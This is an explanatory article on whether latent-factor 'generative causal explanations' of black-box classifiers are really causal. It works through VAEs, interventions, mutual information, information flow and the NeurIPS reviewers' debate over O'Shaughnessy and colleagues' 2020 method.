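# What "causal" means when latent factors are used to explain a classifier

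## Classifiers, latent factors and interventions

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as scans to diagnoses, loan applications to approval or refusal, or photographs to kinds of animal. Many classifiers are neural networks with so many parameters that nobody can tell from reading them why the network classified a particular scan as a tumour. In one family of explanation methods, researchers use a collection of inputs to learn a few hidden factors that control what the inputs look like, then measure how much the classifier's output changes when they change the value of one factor. Some researchers call the result a causal explanation. The main example, a method that O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, needs neither labelled attributes nor any knowledge of what causes what in the data.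 Whether such a method deserves the word "causal" is disputed, and understanding the dispute requires some generative modelling, some causal inference and a little information theory.

### Black-box classifiers and post-hoc explanations

A classifier is a function f that takes an input X, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of M classes, with the probabilities adding up to one. A classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights might return 0.97 for "3" and 0.03 for "8" for one image. The classifier output, Y, is a class drawn at random with these probabilities, so for this image Y is "3" 97% of the time. Most applications simply take the most probable class, but the random draw makes Y a random variable, so a fall in the probability of "3" from 0.97 to 0.60 changes the distribution of Y even though "3" is still the most probable class.

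An explanation treats a classifier as a black box when it relies only on the classifier's inputs and outputs, not its internal design. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the term slightly more loosely, because their method also requires the gradient of each class probability, which is the rate at which the probability changes as each input value changes. Getting this gradient usually requires having the model itself, not just a web service that answers queries.

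A post-hoc explanation is constructed after training and leaves the classifier unchanged. It can be global, describing how the classifier behaves over a whole dataset, or local, describing why one input received its output. Some researchers fit a decision tree that imitates the classifier. Others look for the smallest change to an input that would flip its class, or for the training examples most responsible for an output. Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for its part in the output. Latent-factor explanations instead use whole aspects of the data, which are easiest to understand through a toy dataset.

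### Latent factors and the variational autoencoder

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues introduce their method with an example similar to this one. Each picture in a collection shows one coloured shape on a white background. The colour ranges from red to blue and the outline from circle to square, and nothing else varies. A classifier sorts the pictures into "red" and "blue" using only their colour.

A picture with 64 by 64 pixels and three colour values per pixel is a list of 12,288 numbers. Nearly all such lists are visual noise. The pictures in the collection differ in just two respects, so two numbers would be enough to describe any of them. A latent factor is a hidden variable of this sort. It does not appear in the data, but it controls some aspect of the data that a generative model produces.

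The standard tool for learning such factors is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. They assume that each data point x, such as a picture, arises in two steps. First, a vector of latent values z is drawn from a prior distribution p(z), and then x is drawn from a distribution p(x | z). Generating x from z is easy, but inferring z from x requires a sum over every possible z, which can't be computed exactly when the model contains a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore train two networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder approximates the inference step by returning a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent factor, given a picture x. Each latent value is then drawn from the Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder maps the resulting z to a probability distribution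 over pictures.

Training adjusts both networks to increase the quantity

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and the expectation runs over draws of z from it. The first term is large when the decoder reproduces the original picture well. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two coincide. It pulls the encoder's distribution towards the prior. With Gaussians the penalty for a single factor works out at ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), so a factor costs nothing if the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, but such a factor also carries no information about any of them. *Generative Models* (2026) describes this failure and its opposite, in which the encoder fits the data so closely that fresh draws from the prior land in regions that training hardly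 covered. A usable model lies somewhere between the two.

The prior is conventionally a standard Gaussian, in which every factor has mean zero and variance one and the factors are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. Kingma and Welling's version has no adjustable parameters. The modeller therefore assumes independence before training rather than finding it in the pictures.

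The training objective also has no term for colour or outline, so a VAE fitted to the pictures alone might devote one factor to each or mix them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues divide the latent factors into causal factors α and noncausal factors β, and add a training term that rewards a strong influence of α on the classifier output Y. The decoder is the generative map g, which turns values of α and β into a picture. Ideally, for the coloured shapes, α is colour and β is outline. Moving α from one end of its range to the other then turns a red circle into a blue one, and the classifier's output switches from "red" to "blue". Changing β turns the circle into a square without affecting the output.

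### Causal graphs, confounders and the do-operator

Changing α while holding β fixed is an intervention, a term that causal inference defines precisely. The definition starts from a causal graph, which has variables as nodes, arrows that represent direct influence, and no cycles. In *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013), an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X changes the distribution of Y even with all other variables held constant.

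Observed frequencies do not settle which way the arrows in a causal graph point. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from Judea Pearl in which rain and a lawn sprinkler make a pavement slippery. A graph with arrows running from slipperiness to rain can fit the same statistics, but the two graphs differ in what they predict when someone intervenes. Hosing down the pavement to make it slippery would change the chance of rain only if the second graph were correct.

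To describe such actions, Cho (2024), in the lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, writes each variable as assigned by a function of its parents in the graph plus some random noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the assignment for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other assignments unchanged. On the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into X. The observational distribution p(y | x) describes Y among the cases where X happened to equal x, while the interventional distribution p(y | do(x)) describes Y when someone sets X to x in all cases. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. The barometer reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer so that it shows zero does not change the pressure.

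The coloured shapes can illustrate this with numbers. Suppose the pictures come in equal quantities from two workshops and contain only pure reds and blues and perfect circles and squares. Workshop A prints only in red, and nine in ten of its shapes are circles, while workshop B prints only in blue, and nine in ten of its shapes are squares. The classifier recognises colour without error. Tabulating its output against outline gives p(Y = red | circle) = 0.9 and p(Y = red | square) = 0.1, which looks like strong evidence that the classifier responds to outline.

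Now take the whole collection, redraw every outline as a circle and leave the colours alone. Half the pictures are still red, so p(Y = red | do(circle)) = 0.5, and redrawing them all as squares gives 0.5 again. The workshop is a confounder, a common cause of outline and colour that makes outline correlate with the output although outline has no effect on it. If W stands for the workshop, x for the outline and y for the output, the two quantities are

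p(y | x) = Σ p(w | x) p(y | x, w), and
p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(w) p(y | x, w),

with both sums running over the workshops w. Only the weights differ. Seeing a circle raises the probability of workshop A from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas drawing a circle by hand leaves it at 0.5.

The average causal effect of a two-valued X on a two-valued Y is p(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − p(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). For outline it is zero, although the observed frequencies differ by 0.8. For colour it is one, the same as the difference in observed frequencies, because colour's association with the output comes entirely from its own influence. A causal path runs from outline to picture to output, but it has no effect because f does not depend on that part of the picture. Cho uses the same kind of case to argue for defining causal effects through interventions, since an arrow on a graph may stand for a constant function.

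If the workshop was recorded and the graph is known, we can use the sum for p(y | do(x)) to correct for confounding by computing the frequencies within each workshop and averaging them with the weights p(w). If the confounder is hidden, this may be impossible, and Kaddour and colleagues point out that more data will not help. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026), a paper on machine-checked proofs about causality, describes the even worse case of perfect confounding, where a variable U equals 1 with probability p and both X and Y are exact copies of it. Observing X = 1 then makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X = 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p. In the workshops, this corresponds to A making only red circles and B only blue squares, so the collection would contain no red square to show how the classifier treats one. Someone who has the classifier can still draw a red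 square and run the classifier on it, whereas researchers in medicine or economics can seldom run the equivalent experiment.

### Entropy and mutual information

The average causal effect compares two settings of a two-valued variable. Latent factors are continuous and there may be several, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a measure from information theory. The measure is based on entropy, which Shannon (1948) defined in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* as H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits because its outcome is certain.

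Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and an assistant calls out the result. If the assistant is always right, the call removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between call and coin is 1 bit. If the assistant calls at random, the mutual information is zero. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, whichever side came up, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Shannon proved that mutual information is never negative and is zero only when the two variables are independent. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats. One bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so the unreliable assistant provides about 0.368 nats.

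The workshops produce the same figure. The classifier's output is "red" half the time, which is 1 bit of entropy. Once the outline is known, the split is 90 to 10 and the entropy falls to 0.469 bits. Outline and output therefore share 0.531 bits of mutual information, even though changing the outline would never alter the output. Janzing and colleagues make the general point that a common cause can produce nonzero mutual information between two variables with no arrow between them. Mutual information is also symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so it cannot indicate which variable affects which. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues start from information flow, a variant that sets X by intervention instead of observing it. The information flow from outline to output is zero.

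### What the classifier and the data leave open

A person who wants to explain the colour classifier typically has the classifier f and a folder of pictures, but no graph and no labels for colour, outline or workshop. Training adds the generative map g. Because f and g are both programs, anyone can repeatedly set α to a chosen value, generate pictures and record the classifier's output, with no interference from a hidden common cause.

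It is less clear what they have intervened on. In the workshop pictures colour and outline go together, but the prior makes the latent factors independent. A model with one factor purely for colour and another purely for outline would generate red squares as often as red circles, but the workshops do not. A model that fits the pictures and uses α for colour must therefore let α alter the outline as well, in at least four pictures out of five. Cho's notes warn that the latent variables in this kind of model, including the VAE, may or may not correspond to variables in the process that generated the data, and that it is more realistic to regard them as a way of making a neural network more expressive. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues write that the causal reading of their measure depends on their modelling decisions. This leaves open what "causal" can mean when only the classifier and unlabelled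 data are available.

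## The view that a cause is whatever changes the output when it is set

Suppose that a bank's classifier approves or refuses loans based on income alone. Income tends to correlate with education, job and industry, so approved and refused applicants differ in all of these. Kaddour and colleagues use a similar case to show why a refused applicant would want a causal explanation. A method that gives high scores to every feature correlated with income might lead the applicant to consider a new career when a promotion in the old one would be enough. Someone with access to the classifier can find out which features affect its output by experiment, without a theory of why educated people earn more. Resubmitting the application with only the education entry changed leaves the output the same, while changing only the income changes it.

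On one view, calling a latent factor "causal" requires only that setting it changes the classifier's output. This view has a philosophical basis in James Woodward's account of explanation, which *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) applies to algorithms. For Woodward, to explain something is to show what would have been different if someone had intervened. Explaining a black box then means building a model of how its output would change under various interventions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use much the same standard, calling their explanations causal in the sense that changing the learned latent factors changes the statistics of the classifier's output.

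### The classifier as the system under study

Someone who can run a classifier can compute p(y | do(x)) for its inputs and outputs without a causal graph. They can enter any x they like, regardless of what normally determines it, and the probabilities that the classifier returns are p(y | do(x)). No common cause can influence an input that the tester has chosen, and Y cannot affect X when the program computes Y from X. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, argues that nobody can compute p(y | do(x)) for a model without a causal graph, because a hidden common cause, an influence of Y on X or a feedback loop may explain the association between inputs and outputs. This is correct for someone who has only a log of past inputs and outputs.

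Other papers also treat classifiers this way. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) models a classifier as a two-layer causal system in which the input variables determine the output, and assumes that the inputs do not affect one another. The method in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) estimates the effect of each input on the output of any model that a user can probe, without access to its internal structure. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) states most clearly that the causal structure under study is the model's and "a priori has nothing to do with the one in the world". It also grants that causal language adds nothing formally new in this setting, since every variable is open to inspection.

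The claim is limited to the classifier's output. If income changes the bank's decision, it does not follow that income makes people repay their loans. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) regard the change in a prediction after a change in a feature as inherently an association, and study when it also indicates a direct cause of the outcome. A defender of the view can consistently accept their conditions, because the view is about effects on the prediction.

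### From latent factors to output

Unlike a loan application, which has an entry for income, a picture has no entry for colour or outline. Changing one of a picture's 12,288 numbers rarely makes a noticeable difference, and changing many of them independently produces noise. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore place the generative map g in front of the classifier, so that the user sets latent factors instead of pixels. In the causal graph, arrows run from α and β to X and from X to Y. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of their paper described this graph as a simple chain.

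They chose this graph on three principles. First, the graph should describe how the data depend functionally on their causes, not just which quantities correlate, because otherwise an intervention on α would have no definite meaning. Second, the explanation should concern the classifier's output, not the true class, so if the colour classifier wrongly labels purple shapes as red, the explanation has to reproduce that mistake. Third, the graph should contain a causal path from X to Y, because f computes Y from X.

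The last two principles are hard to dispute, but the first is more demanding than it looks. It holds automatically for pictures generated by g, because g computes X from α and β, and the random numbers behind α and β have no common cause. It is an assumption for pictures from the two workshops, because the workshop determined both colour and outline. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues refer to the structure "of the data", but they intervene only on generated pictures.

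The graph does not distinguish α from β. Both are independent causes of X, and swapping their names would leave the arrows unchanged. The difference is in the functions. Changing either α or β changes the picture, but ideally f responds only to the aspects of the picture that α controls. Training has to achieve this, so it needs a measure of how strongly α influences Y.

### Information flow

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues set two requirements for the measure. It should capture every kind of functional dependence, because g and f may both be complicated and nonlinear, and a measure that detects only a shift in an average could miss part of their effect. It should also capture indirect influence, because α affects Y only through X. They choose information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani developed for complex systems in general.

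To find out where a river's water goes, one can add a dye or a radioactive substance that the river does not normally contain and look for it downstream. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, begin with this technique. By analogy, one could inject random noise into a system, making sure that it is uncorrelated with anything already there, and measure the mutual information between the noise and other parts of the system. Any mutual information would then indicate a flow from the point of injection. The analogy fails in one respect. Flows of water are additive, so a very small dose of dye reveals the flow in the undisturbed river. Flows of information are not additive, and the response to injected noise need not match what happens in the undisturbed system. Ay and Polani therefore define the flow through interventions in a causal graph:

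I(U→V) = Σ p(u) Σ p(v | do(u)) log [ p(v | do(u)) / p̄(v) ], where
p̄(v) = Σ p(u′) p(v | do(u′)).

The outer sum runs over the values of U and the inner one over the values of V. For continuous variables such as α, the sums become integrals. Setting U to each value u in turn gives one distribution of V per value. The average of these distributions, weighted by how often each u normally occurs, is p̄. The flow is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distributions from p̄, with the same weights. If setting U makes no difference to V, every distribution equals p̄ and the flow is zero. Replacing p(v | do(u)) with p(v | u) throughout would give ordinary mutual information. Unlike mutual information, the flow from U to V can differ from the flow from V to U.

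Ay and Polani show with small examples how much the replacement matters. In one example, two devices, one showing 0 and the other 1, exchange values at every time step. In one version each device copies the other, and in the other version each inverts its own value and ignores its neighbour. Both versions produce the same record, so no statistic computed from the record can distinguish them. If someone intervenes to fix the receiving device's own past, the information flow from its neighbour is 1 bit in the copying version and zero in the inverting version. This is about the best argument available for the view that a cause is whatever changes the output when it is set, because whether one device affects the other has an answer that only an intervention can reveal, and a classifier permits any number of interventions.

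In the latent-factor method, the values of α resemble the dye because they come from a random-number generator. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the information flow from α to Y in their graph equals the mutual information I(α;Y), which they use as their causal objective C.

In another example from Ay and Polani, the effect of setting one variable depends on whether another is held fixed. Variables X and Y each copy a fair coin W, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. Z is therefore always 0, and setting W to heads or tails does not change it. But if an intervention holds Y fixed, X still copies W, so Z depends entirely on W. The flow from W to Z rises from zero to 1 bit.

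A classifier that accepts only red circles and blue squares behaves similarly. Let α be colour and β outline, with both colours and both outlines equally likely. The classifier accepts half the pictures whether α is set to red or to blue, so the information flow from colour to output is zero. Yet recolouring any picture while keeping its outline reverses the decision. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues write that an aspect of the data helps to explain the classifier if changing it changes the output while the other aspects stay fixed, but C averages over β instead of fixing it. They partly make up for this by measuring the influence of all the causal factors jointly. A model that assigns both colour and outline to α would score one bit on this classifier.

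### The training objective

Training looks for the generative map g that maximises

C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

The data-fidelity term D increases as the distribution of generated pictures gets closer to that of the real ones, and λ sets its weight. When g is the decoder of a VAE, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the VAE's own training objective as D. The classifier does not change during training, but its gradient is needed because improving g requires knowing how a small change in each pixel would change the class probabilities.

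C is a mutual information, equal to H(Y) − H(Y | α), where the second term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains when α is fixed and β varies freely. If β controls an aspect of the picture that affects the classifier's output, that aspect adds to the remaining uncertainty, so moving it to α raises C. The objective therefore discourages β from influencing the output, but no term forces that influence to zero.

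Without D, the method could produce explanations that are true but useless. A classifier returns probabilities for any list of 12,288 numbers, including noise, and *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* points out that intervening on all the input variables can produce any input. A generative map trained on C alone could therefore get the highest possible score by generating two kinds of noise, if the classifier confidently labelled one "red" and the other "blue". O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the everyday examples of a loan applicant, who could not use an explanation that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan, and a doctor, who would be unhappy to learn that a diagnosis system depends on a biologically implausible attribute. They think a change in the output is meaningful only if the altered combination of aspects occurs naturally in the data.

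This requirement is in slight tension with the rest of the view. If a cause is whatever changes the output when someone sets it, both kinds of noise are causes too. D limits the interventions to those a user would care about, so the explanation depends on a dataset as well as on the classifier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge this. The user may train the explainer on the classifier's training data or on any other collection, and the result shows which aspects of that collection affect the classifier's output. If the collection contained only red shapes, a faithful model would find no causal factor for the colour classifier, because the output would always be "red".

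### Estimating the influence by sampling

When g and f are neural networks, no formula gives the value of C, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimate it by sampling at every training step. They draw a value of α from the prior, draw many values of β, generate one picture from each pair, and run the classifier on each picture. Averaging the class probabilities over these pictures gives an estimate of p(y | α). They repeat this for many values of α and average the results to estimate p(y). The estimate of C is the entropy of this overall average minus the mean entropy of the averages for each α.

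Suppose α is drawn twice for the colour classifier. The average probability of "red" is 0.97 for the first draw and 0.03 for the second. The overall average is 0.50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate average has an entropy of about 0.194 bits. The estimate is the difference, 0.806 bits or 0.558 nats. Now suppose α controls outline and β controls colour. The classifier is as sure about each picture as before, but every value of α now comes with a mixture of red and blue pictures, so each separate average is close to 0.50 and the estimate is close to zero. This is why the averaging over β has to be done before the entropy is calculated.

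In their main image experiments, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used 100 draws of α and 25 draws of β for each, so every training step required 2,500 generated images, or 20 million passes through the decoder and the classifier over 8,000 steps. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, reproduced the main image results as a course project at the University of Amsterdam and found this step computationally demanding compared with training an ordinary VAE. The computation required was one of the obstacles when they tried to extend the method to a film-review classifier, where they could not separate causal from noncausal factors.

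Small samples also make the estimate slightly too high. If α has no effect and β alone decides between two equally likely outputs, the average over 25 draws of β will seldom be exactly 0.50, and any deviation looks like an influence of α. The error averages about 0.02 nats, and the maximum C for two classes is 0.693 nats. This hardly matters for a factor with a strong influence, but a very small positive C is not evidence of influence.

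### Choosing the number of causal factors

The user has to choose the number of causal factors K, the number of noncausal factors L, and the weight λ. If λ is too small, g generates unrealistic pictures that change the classifier's output, and if it is too large, C has no effect on what the factors become. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat the choice as a constrained problem of making C as large as possible without letting data fidelity fall too far. They start with no causal factors, train on D alone, and add noncausal factors until D stops improving, which gives the total number of factors needed. They then convert one noncausal factor into a causal one and raise λ until D returns to roughly its earlier value. They repeat this conversion step until C stops rising, and keep the settings from just before that point.

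They ended up with one causal and seven noncausal factors for a classifier of handwritten threes and eights, and two causal and four noncausal factors for a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, with λ = 0.05 in both cases.

Verhoeven and colleagues found the description of this procedure vague, and the published code did not include it. To implement it, they had to decide when a value has reached a plateau or come close enough to another value. They defined a plateau as a point after which the trend reverses. They counted D as close enough when it was within 5% of its target, or when the next step would take it further away. They started λ at 0.001 and multiplied it by about 3.2 at each step. Other choices would have been just as reasonable, so the number of factors called "causal" depends partly on where the user decides that C has levelled off.

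The value of C also provides a check on the finished model, because if α determines Y almost completely, Y can be guessed from α with few errors. For the clothing classifier, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues obtained a C of 1.03 nats, out of a maximum for three classes of log 3, or about 1.10 nats. Knowing α therefore leaves at most 0.069 nats of uncertainty about Y, or about 0.10 bits. Information theory shows that, at this level, the error rate of the best guess cannot exceed half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so the best guess from α is wrong in at most 5% of cases. They conclude that the causal factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour. However, the calculation averages over generated pictures, so it applies to real ones only to the extent that D has made the two alike. They also trained a model with far fewer parameters. Its factors still separated roughly into those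 that affect the classifier and those that do not, but its pictures only weakly resembled the training data.

### What a user receives

To explain the classifier as a whole, the user takes several pictures, passes each through the encoder to get its latent values, and moves one factor through its range while holding the others fixed. The decoder produces a row of pictures for each starting picture, and the classifier labels every picture in the row. For the coloured shapes, the label would switch somewhere along a row where α varies and stay the same along a row where β varies. Because training used no names for the factors, the user has to look at the rows and name each factor.

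The same model can also explain a single decision. Suppose the classifier has labelled a purple square "red". The encoder returns a value of α for this square, which shows how close the square is to the point where the label switches. Sweeping α from there shows which change in colour would have produced "blue", and sweeping β shows that no change of outline would have. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that one could also search the latent factors for the smallest change that alters the output. This would be much easier than searching all possible pictures, because there are only a few factors and the decoder keeps the results realistic.

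A sweep starts from the model's reconstruction of the picture, which never exactly matches the original. If the classifier labels the two differently, the sweep explains a decision that the classifier did not make about the original. A user can check for this by running the classifier on both.

### The modelling decisions behind the causal reading

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that the causal reading depends on their modelling decisions, most importantly the decision to make the latent factors independent. They rely on the VAE's prior to enforce this independence, and suggest that priors which encourage it more strongly would make their causal graph more valid.

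How much this matters depends on the pictures. α and β are independent by construction among generated pictures, but if α is colour and β is outline, the encoder would return strongly correlated values for the pictures from the two workshops. Setting α in the model is still an intervention on the classifier's input, but it does not obviously correspond to any intervention on the process that made the pictures.

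O'Shaughnessy and colleagues consider dropping the assumption of independence in future work. The expression for information flow would become more complicated, but they expect the sampling procedure to generalise easily. They think the greater obstacle is learning latent factors that have their own causal structure.

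## The view that the measure is only mutual information

Making the latent factors independent also simplifies the measure of influence. In the graph that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose, the information flow from α to Y equals the mutual information I(α;Y), so nobody has to calculate an interventional distribution separately. But because mutual information measures association, some of the paper's reviewers concluded that the causal vocabulary adds nothing. On this view, the method finds latent factors that are informative about the classifier's output, and the paper should have called them "informative" instead of "causal".

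### Why setting α and observing it give the same result

Information flow and mutual information have the same formula, except that information flow uses p(y | do(α)) where mutual information uses p(y | α). The two measures are equal if these two distributions are. In the graph, α and β are independent causes of the picture X, and Y depends only on X, so the joint distribution is

p(α) p(β) p(x | α, β) p(y | x).

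Suppose someone observes that α has a certain value. Among such cases, the distribution of Y is

p(y | α) = Σ p(β | α) p(x | α, β) p(y | x),

with the sum running over all β and x. Since α and β are independent, p(β | α) is just p(β).

Now suppose someone sets α to the same value. No arrows point into α, so the intervention has none to delete, and the only change is that a fixed value replaces the random draw. β still follows p(β), and the distribution of Y is

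p(y | do(α)) = Σ p(β) p(x | α, β) p(y | x).

The two sums are identical. The formula for information flow also contains p̄(y), the average of p(y | do(α)) over the values of α, and this average is now simply p(y). The flow becomes

I(α→Y) = Σ p(α) Σ p(y | α) log [ p(y | α) / p(y) ],

which is the mutual information I(α;Y).

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the information flow from α to Y equals their mutual information by using one of the rules of Pearl's do-calculus, which convert interventional probabilities into observational ones. The rule permits replacing do(α) with α if Y would be independent of α in a graph without the arrows that leave α. Deleting the arrow from α to X leaves α unconnected, so the condition holds. They also prove a more general result, that the flow equals the conditional mutual information I(α;Y | β) when a second intervention holds β fixed. This quantity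 is one bit for the classifier that accepts only red circles and blue squares.

Ay and Polani reported a similar equality in the paper that introduced information flow. In a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, the flow from an earlier stretch to a later one equals the mutual information between them. They add that this equality breaks down for flows among the components of a composite system. The latent-factor graph is such a chain if α and β count as a single variable, so the flow from the pair to Y equals the mutual information even if α and β are correlated. But α alone is only one component of the pair, so whether its flow to Y equals the mutual information depends on how α and β are related.

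### The reviewers' objection

The NeurIPS conference accepted O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper and published its four anonymous reviews. Reviewer 1 wrote that the causal framing was unnecessary because α and β are both root nodes, with no arrows pointing into them, which makes do-operations and counterfactuals trivial. The reviewer also wrote that the graph has no mediating nodes. This is not quite right, because X lies between α and Y, but X makes no difference to the proof. Reviewer 3 made the similar but milder point that in a simple chain, any argument about interventions immediately reduces to one about information, so the equality is more an observation than a result.

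Reviewer 2 questioned the measure itself, because mutual information measures a type of correlation. Reviewer 4 called the connection between causality and mutual information insightful but thought the word "causal" had too many meanings. Readers might expect the method to uncover causal connections between features, when it deals only with the connection between a feature and the class. The reviewer added that the abstract's definition, that changing the latent factors changes the output statistics, does little to distinguish the method from many other post-hoc explanations. Reviewer 4 suggested "informative" instead, partly because it would make clear how close the method is to InfoGAN, a generative model whose training rewards mutual information between some latent factors and the generated images.

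In their response, which NeurIPS also published, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues agreed that mutual information is in general correlative and that their argument is very simple, but replied that the argument depends crucially on making α and β independent. They promised to put more emphasis on the aspects of the model that permit a causal reading. They also agreed with Reviewer 4 that mutual information can justify an explanation method without causality, and said they had reworked passages that seemed to play down earlier methods based on mutual information.

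Reviewer 1 then raised the score from 5 to 6 and Reviewer 4 from 6 to 7, and both welcomed the planned changes to the storyline. Reviewer 2 kept the original score and wrote that "you can never measure causality with a statistical association metric". Reviewer 3 still thought the theoretical results were almost immediate. The meta-reviewer leaned towards accepting O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper, but wrote that "the feeling that causality is not really needed here still remains" and asked for a clearer account of why mutual information is a good measure of causal influence.

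Reviewer 2's claim that no measure of association can measure causation is much stronger than the others, because it implies that the proof is wrong or irrelevant. Someone can accept the proof and still find the causal vocabulary unnecessary or misleading, as Reviewers 1 and 4 did.

### Association with only one source

One of the postulates that Janzing and colleagues propose for measures of causal strength contradicts Reviewer 2. If the true causal graph is a single arrow from X to Y, they hold that the arrow's strength should equal I(X;Y). They agree that mutual information measures statistical dependence, but in this graph X's influence on Y produces all of the dependence, because X and Y have no common cause and Y does not influence X. When the assistant miscalls one coin toss in ten, the call and the toss share 0.531 bits of mutual information, all of which comes from the toss's effect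 on the call.

Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure has to satisfy their postulates. The latent-factor graph also has four variables. Averaging over β and X reduces it to a single arrow from α to Y, with β as part of the noise, and the postulate then gives exactly the causal objective C. If β stays in the graph as a second, independent cause of Y, their measure gives I(α;Y | β) instead. They also reject information flow as a general measure of an arrow's strength. A defender can therefore use their postulate to show that mutual information sometimes measures causal influence, but their theory as a whole does not single out C.

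### The sampling as a randomised experiment

A more direct defence is that the procedure for estimating C is a randomised experiment, though neither the paper nor the authors' response spells this out. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that elderly people request more often than others, and that fails more often in elderly people. Comparing infection rates between people who chose the vaccine and people who did not would mix the effect of the vaccine with the effect of age. Distributing the same number of doses at random breaks the link between age and vaccination, so any difference in infection rates beyond chance is an effect of the vaccine. Few people would say that such a trial had found only a correlation, even though the difference in rates is a measure of association.

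The estimate of C comes from the same kind of design. A random-number generator assigns a value to α independently of β, the generative map g produces an image from the two, and the classifier f labels it. The value of α corresponds to the treatment, and each new draw of β corresponds to a patient. Reviewer 2's claim is correct for mutual information calculated from data of unknown origin, but not from an experiment like this one.

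The closest argument to this one in the literature is Ay and Polani's comparison with dye in a river. Their warning that injected noise disturbs the system does not apply here, because the generative model normally draws α at random from its prior.

The comparison with a trial also weakens the complaint that do-operations are trivial in this graph. They are equally trivial in a randomised trial, where only chance determines who gets the treatment. Medical researchers go to great expense to arrange this. Arranging it in a latent-factor model takes almost no effort, but the intervention is still an experiment.

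The experiment, however, tests the combination of g and f. It shows how α affects the classifier's output on generated pictures, much as a drug trial on mice shows how the drug affects mice.

Reviewer 4's objection holds up better. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues themselves write that their argument provides a causal interpretation for methods such as InfoGAN. By the same reasoning, any method that draws latent values at random and measures their mutual information with something computed from them is causal. The word "causal" would be accurate for all of these methods, but it would not distinguish this one from the others.

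The term "informative" also has a drawback, because readers cannot tell from it whether changing a factor would change the classifier's output. In the workshop pictures, outline is informative about the colour classifier's output but does not influence it.

### Two copies of one coin

Ay and Polani's example, in which X and Y both copy a fair coin W, also shows how the two measures can differ. X and Y always agree, so they share 1 bit of mutual information. But if someone sets X to heads or tails regardless of W, Y still copies W and is heads half the time. In the formula for information flow, p(y | do(x)) and p̄(y) are therefore both ½, which makes the logarithm of their ratio, and hence the flow, zero.

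The proof for α fails for X because an arrow runs from W to X. Observing that X is heads reveals that W is heads and therefore that Y is too, while setting X to heads reveals nothing about W.

Latent factors can behave like the two copies. Suppose α and β are standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8 that comes from a common cause, and a classifier uses only β, returning "red" if β is positive and "blue" otherwise. α and β then have the same sign in about 80% of cases, so knowing the sign of α removes about 0.27 bits of uncertainty about the output Y. The exact value of α is at least as informative as its sign, so I(α;Y) is at least 0.27 bits. But setting α does not change β, the only factor the classifier uses, so the information flow from α to Y is zero. A test based on mutual information would therefore count α as a causal factor, even though changing α never changes the output.

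Mutual information can also be zero when α has a causal effect. Suppose the correlation is −0.5 and the classifier returns "red" when α + 2β is positive. When α is high, β tends to be low, which exactly cancels the effect of α on the average value of α + 2β. The two are therefore uncorrelated and, being jointly Gaussian, independent, so I(α;Y) is zero. Yet setting α to 1 instead of −1, with β left to vary as before, raises the probability of "red" from 31% to 69%.

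Independence of α and β is sufficient for the two measures to be equal, but not necessary. The measures would also agree if α and β were correlated because α influenced β, since setting α would then change β in the same way that observing α changes what one expects of β. In an ordinary decoder, however, α and β are separate inputs, so setting one never changes the other, and any correlation must come from how someone chose their values.

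Reviewer 1 also suggested adding unobserved confounders to make the graph more reasonable. A common cause of α and β would make the do-operation nontrivial, as the reviewer wanted, but the equality would then generally not hold. In their response, published by NeurIPS, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues said they kept the factors independent because they thought this would produce simpler and more useful explanations when there are no labels to give the factors a meaning.

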